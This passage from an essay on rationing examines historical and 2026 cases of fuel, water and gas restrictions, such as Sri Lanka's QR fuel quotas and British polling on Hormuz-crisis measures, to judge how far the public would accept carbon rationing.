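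The Dutch government banned Sunday driving from 4 November 1973 and rationed petrol from 12 January 1974. It ended rationing on 4 February because more oil was arriving than it had expected. Three weeks of rationing was too short to show whether people would have tolerated it for long. Most rich countries used less oil in 1974, but higher prices and a recession would have reduced demand even without appeals to save fuel.

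### Water in Cape Town

After three unusually dry years, Cape Town warned in January 2018 that it might soon reach "Day Zero", when it would shut off most taps and residents would have to queue for 25 litres of water each a day. The daily limit at the time was 87 litres per person, and the mayor complained that 60 percent of residents were using more. From February the city lowered the limit to 50 litres.

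Besides appealing to people, the city raised charges steeply for heavy users, lowered the pressure in the pipes and fitted some homes with devices that cut off the water once a household had used its daily allowance. It also published an online map showing which households were keeping to the target. Farmers released water from their own dams. Day Zero never came, and after good winter rains the city began relaxing the limit in October. Water use then rose slowly but stayed well below its level before the drought.

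The strictest limit lasted eight months, and nobody can say how much of the saving came from public spirit. Still, the case shows that people can halve their water use when they can see the shortage and their neighbours' efforts. But the people who saved water would have had to queue for it themselves, whereas most of the benefit of cutting a household's emissions goes to strangers. The burden was unequal, too. Many richer residents drilled boreholes to keep their gardens green, while people in informal settlements already used very little water.

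### Covid-19

During the pandemic, governments asked people to give up social contact instead of goods. The average British adult had about three contacts a day at the start of the March 2020 lockdown, compared with nearly eleven in a pre-pandemic survey. England had some legal restrictions on and off for almost two years.

People tired of some rules faster than others. Anna Petherick and her colleagues studied fourteen countries and found that people gradually became a little less careful about keeping their distance, while more of them wore masks. Wearing a mask takes little effort and becomes a habit, but staying away from friends gets harder over time. If climate measures work the same way, people may get used to a lower speed limit more easily than to a shrinking petrol ration.

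In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven his family from London to Durham during the lockdown. Confidence in the government then fell much more in England than in Scotland or Wales, whose own governments set the rules there. This fits the idea of conditional consent, although people could lose confidence in ministers and still stay at home.

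People complied partly because they consented, but also because they feared catching the disease, the police could fine them and most of the places they might have gone were closed. The British government also paid up to 80 percent of the wages of employees who could not work, and few plans for a carbon ration include anything as generous.

### Europe's gas savings of 2022 and 2023

After Russia cut its gas supplies, European Union governments agreed in July 2022 on a voluntary target of reducing gas use by 15 percent between August 2022 and March 2023, compared with the previous five years. Consumption fell by almost 18 percent, but the winter was mild and the wholesale price had briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August, more than ten times its usual level.

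The timing of gas savings in Germany helps to separate the effect of prices from that of appeals. Industry, which bought much of its gas at market prices, began using less in September 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine and any appeals. Households and small firms saved substantially only from March 2022, just after the invasion. Many still had fixed-price contracts, so current prices cannot fully explain their savings. They may have wanted to support Ukraine, feared a shortage or expected higher bills. Oliver Ruhnau and his colleagues estimated that German gas consumption in the second half of 2022 was 23 percent lower than it would normally have been in the same weather.

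In 2023 the German government subsidised an amount of gas equal to 80 percent of each household's earlier use. Households paid the full price for anything above that, and they kept the whole subsidy even if they used less. The policy therefore protected households while still rewarding them for saving gas. But it gave the most to those who had used the most before, which did not fit the wartime principle of fair shares.

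European gas use was still far below its old level in early 2024, long after prices had dropped from their peak. By then some factories had closed, and people had installed heat pumps and solar panels. Such savings can last without continued sacrifice.

### The first response to the crisis of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded by blocking the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil normally passed. Bittle (2026), in *Why the Iran war hasn’t caused a global oil crisis*, puts the immediate loss at 15 million barrels a day.

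Most governments began by making fuel cheaper. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Iran war analysis*, counted 185 measures by 60 governments in a little over a month. At least 28 countries had cut fuel taxes and another 17 had capped fuel prices. Only about 23 measures aimed to limit the use of transport, and some of those cut train fares. Tax cuts and price caps gave drivers less reason to save fuel during a shortage.

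Asian countries, which bought most of the oil that came through the strait, asked more of people. The Philippines declared a national energy emergency on 24 March. Some governments told their staff to wear short sleeves instead of suits, according to CP24 (2026). DW's *How countries are tackling the global energy crisis* (2026) also reports four-day working weeks and less air conditioning. Several governments limited fuel purchases or driving.

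| Country | When | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Early March | 2 litres a day for a motorcycle, 10 for a car |
| Sri Lanka | From 15 March | 5 litres a week for a motorcycle, 15 for a car, 200 for a lorry |
| Slovenia | From 23 March | 50 litres a day for private motorists, 200 for businesses and farmers |
| Myanmar | By early April | Private cars on the road only on alternate days |
| India | From June | 200 litres of diesel a day per vehicle, for up to 90 days |
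| Indonesia (city of Makassar) | September | Subsidised fuel on alternate days, by number plate |

The Slovenian and Indian limits required almost no sacrifice from ordinary drivers, since 50 litres fills the tank of most cars. Slovenia mainly wanted to stop people from Austria and other neighbouring countries from crossing the border for its cheaper petrol.

India's problem came from its own price control. State-owned companies sold diesel at filling stations in Delhi for 95.20 rupees a litre, while factories and other bulk buyers paid 134.50, so bulk buyers sent their vehicles to the pumps. In Britain in 1941, a price freeze without rationing had emptied the shops in much the same way. The Hitavada's *Centre limits diesel sales to 200 litres per vehicle in a day* (2026) reports that the Indian government responded by capping sales and banning industrial and commercial users from buying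 at filling stations. By late September the private chain Jio-bp had reportedly set its own limit of 50 litres of diesel per customer per day. Sahoo (2026), in *Jio-BP, Nayara Energy Impose Limits On Diesel Purchases, PSUs To Follow*, reports that the industry expected the state-owned companies to do the same.

### Rationing by the day and by the week

Bangladesh and Sri Lanka both set limits low enough for ordinary people to notice, but they designed them differently. The Daily Ittefaq's *Fuel rationing starts today* (2026) describes Bangladesh's daily limits for each type of vehicle. At first, filling stations had no shared record of who had already bought fuel, so a driver could buy it at several stations. Dhaka Tribune quotes officials who admitted that some people had collected fuel several times.

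A daily limit also meant frequent queueing. Global Voices' *Bangladesh's energy crisis worsens as US's war on Iran drags on* (2026) describes Rashid Ahmed, a delivery rider in Dhaka who queued for two hours on 10 March at the third station he had tried since dawn. He earned nothing while he waited. That day the government raised the limit for ride-sharing motorcycles from two litres to five. British officials in the Second World War had also given extra cheese to farm workers, but they had planned for special needs before rationing began.

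The Bangladeshi government had also cut deliveries to filling stations to 25 percent below demand. Station owners objected, and in the city of Khulna they stopped collecting fuel from the depot. In mid-March, Prothom Alo's *Govt to lift fuel purchase limits on petrol, octane and diesel* reported that the government would lift the purchase limits, little more than a week after imposing them.

The shortage continued, and the government tested a "Fuel Pass" app at two filling stations in Dhaka, where staff scanned a QR code to check a motorcyclist's allowance. It later extended the app to cars. In late April, according to The Financial Express, the prime minister said he had removed the limits on fuel for the police, ambulances and fire engines. An MP had complained that the police were cutting night patrols to save fuel and that crime was rising.

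Sri Lanka already had a QR system from its 2022 economic crisis, and it needed the system quickly because drivers had started to stock up on fuel. Newsfirst (2026) reported that the country released 45 days' worth of fuel in nine days. From 15 March, every vehicle owner had a weekly quota, which Sri Lanka's Ministry of Energy (2026) set by type of vehicle. A car that burned 7.5 litres per 100 kilometres could travel about 200 kilometres on its quota. Drivers could refuel only on alternate days, depending on the last digit of their number plate.

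The Sri Lankan scheme is the nearest recent equivalent of a wartime petrol ration. The government suspended the quotas for petrol vehicles for a week in April but kept the alternate-day rule (Ada Derana, *QR code not necessary for petrol-powered vehicles until April 18*, 2026). Ten days later, Bandara (2026) reported in *Sri Lanka to retain QR fuel system indefinitely amid global oil uncertainty* that officials had set no end date. The scheme was still running in late August, when a minister said it had cut diesel use by 10 percent and petrol use by 9 percent, a reduction he called relatively limited (Daily FT, *QR fuel distribution to continue*, 2026).

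These savings are hard to interpret. Sales had surged just before rationing began, so the result depends heavily on which months officials compared. Higher prices and a four-day working week would also have reduced driving. But more than five months of rationing in a democracy, without a war at home, is better evidence than any opinion poll that people will tolerate a fuel ration, though it is weaker evidence that they liked it.

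In November long queues formed in parts of Sri Lanka after private companies, which were losing money, cut their fuel supplies. The state oil company denied there was a shortage. It identified 52 places without a state filling station nearby, and the private companies agreed to supply those first, according to Daily FT's *CPC rules out fuel shortage* (2026). A quota was of little use to drivers there if the local pump was empty. Roodhouse drew the same conclusion from wartime Britain, where support for rationing depended on everyone being able to get the full ration.

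### Protests

Most of the unrest in 2026 was about prices and shortages. Irish protesters blocked roads and ports for a week in April, and their government then faced a vote of no confidence. In September, Syrians blocked main roads with burning tyres after the authorities raised fuel and gas prices by up to 40 percent. Ynet's *Burning tires, empty pumps* (2026) also describes French fishermen blockading fuel depots and riots in Guatemala City over shortages. In France, fuel protests continued into October and merged with riots during a wider student movement.

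Rationing also caused protests among people whose income depended on fuel. Taxi drivers in Makassar, who needed far more fuel than most motorists, demonstrated, and filling station owners in Khulna refused to cooperate.

The protests about high prices do not show that people mind rationing less. Many more countries had price rises than rationing, so there were more chances for protests about prices. In Makassar, people also faced cooking gas shortages and repeated power cuts, which could have made them angry under any system of distribution.

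### From a calm summer to a hard winter

By July the crisis looked milder than many experts had predicted. Australia had expected to ration fuel and European airlines had warned of mass cancellations, but Bittle found that the world had so far adapted. China was importing less oil, and countries outside the Gulf were producing more. Oil had reached about $118 a barrel in March but was down to around $70 at the start of July.

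But oil was back above $100 by the end of that month and, after a dip in August, reached $109 in early September. Even Iran, a major oil producer, was running out of petrol. The Irish Times' *Long queues form at petrol stations in Iran* (2026) puts Iran's shortfall at 15 million litres a day, after an American blockade and attacks on its refineries. On 20 October European gas prices reached their highest level since December 2022. The International Energy Agency warned in November that consumers might have to bear more of the burden as other protections ran out. In early December the strait was still largely closed.

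Scientists expect the world's carbon dioxide emissions from oil to fall by about 2 percent in 2026, partly because more people are driving electric cars. Randers and Gilding's plan to halve all greenhouse gas emissions in five years would need cuts of about 13 percent a year. Even the savings Sri Lanka reported under rationing were smaller than that.

### What Britons said they would accept

Between 3 and 7 April, Ipsos asked 1,136 British adults what the government should do if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed. The main results are in *Public opinion hardens against Iran war as economic concerns persist* (2026), and the shares opposed are in the Ipsos slides, *Attitudes toward Iran war and Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026).

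| Measure | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how much petrol companies can raise prices | 77% | 7% |
| Make people work from home if they can | 51% | 17% |
| Lower the motorway speed limit by 10 mph | 39% | 31% |
| Limit the number of flights each citizen can take | 34% | 33% |
| Ration food or personal care items per purchase | 25% | 42% |
| Limit how often drivers can refuel | 24% | 40% |
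| Limit the days on which people can drive | 16% | 54% |

People preferred measures that restricted companies to measures that restricted them. Compulsory home working was the exception, but many office workers like working from home, and people who can't do their jobs there would have lost nothing. British housewives in 1942 had similarly wanted to keep price control after the war more than they wanted to keep rationing.

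The gap between this 25 percent and the 91 percent of housewives who approved of rationing in 1942 is less discouraging than it looks, because Ipsos asked about rules that would not guarantee anyone a fair share. One was a limit on how many items a person could buy at one time, which supermarkets impose to stop panic buying. A shopper with enough time and money could come back the next day. The questions about cars gave the example of restrictions by odd and even number plates, which would control when people filled up or drove but not how much petrol they used.

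The limit on flights was much closer to a real ration because it would give every citizen the same allowance. Opinion was almost evenly divided, with support close to what Lindgren had found for fuel rationing.

In a poll published in May, the research company Survation tested views on fairness more directly by asking more than 2,000 British adults what should happen if aviation fuel ran short. Sixty-six percent would restrict private jets before cancelling ordinary passenger flights, and 20 percent would cancel the ordinary flights. Majorities of Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green and Reform voters chose to restrict the jets, according to The Independent's *Private jet travel should be restricted amid fuel shortage fears* (2026).

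Possible, an environmental group that campaigns against private jets, paid for the poll. Respondents had to choose between other people's luxury and their own holidays, so the result is hardly surprising. It is good evidence that people want the rich to give something up first, but not that they would then give up their own flights. The government said that private aircraft use a very small proportion of fuel compared with the rest of the industry. But Possible calculates, in a figure The Independent also reports, that private jets in Britain burn as much fuel in a year as about 730,000 family holidays to the Mediterranean.

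### Why 2026 is an imperfect test

The shortage came from a war that most Britons opposed. In the April poll, 65 percent disapproved of the American strikes on Iran and 16 percent approved. Most Americans opposed the war as well. Unlike a family that went without butter in 1940 to help win a war it supported, a driver who gave up petrol in 2026 was coping with the results of somebody else's decision, and may have felt that those responsible should pay.

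Few people seem to have thought that their survival was at stake. Ipsos found that 74 percent of Britons were concerned about the country's safety and security, but only 49 percent about the effect on themselves. The most common concern was the price of fuel and energy, at 86 percent. Ipsos did not ask whether people thought Britain was in mortal danger, so these answers are only a rough guide.

Trust in the government was also low. Thirty-one percent thought it was handling the conflict well and 35 percent thought it was handling it badly. By contrast, 79 percent had approved of Lord Woolton's work as Minister of Food in May 1942. A more trusted government might have won more support for the same limits.

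Some of these differences make the crisis a better guide to climate policy than the Second World War. A government that rationed carbon would probably also face low trust and voters more worried about their bills than their lives. But the British were judging hypothetical measures after only five weeks of crisis, and opinions can change once a scheme begins. Polling in Sri Lanka would be more useful, because drivers there have lived with a fuel ration for months.
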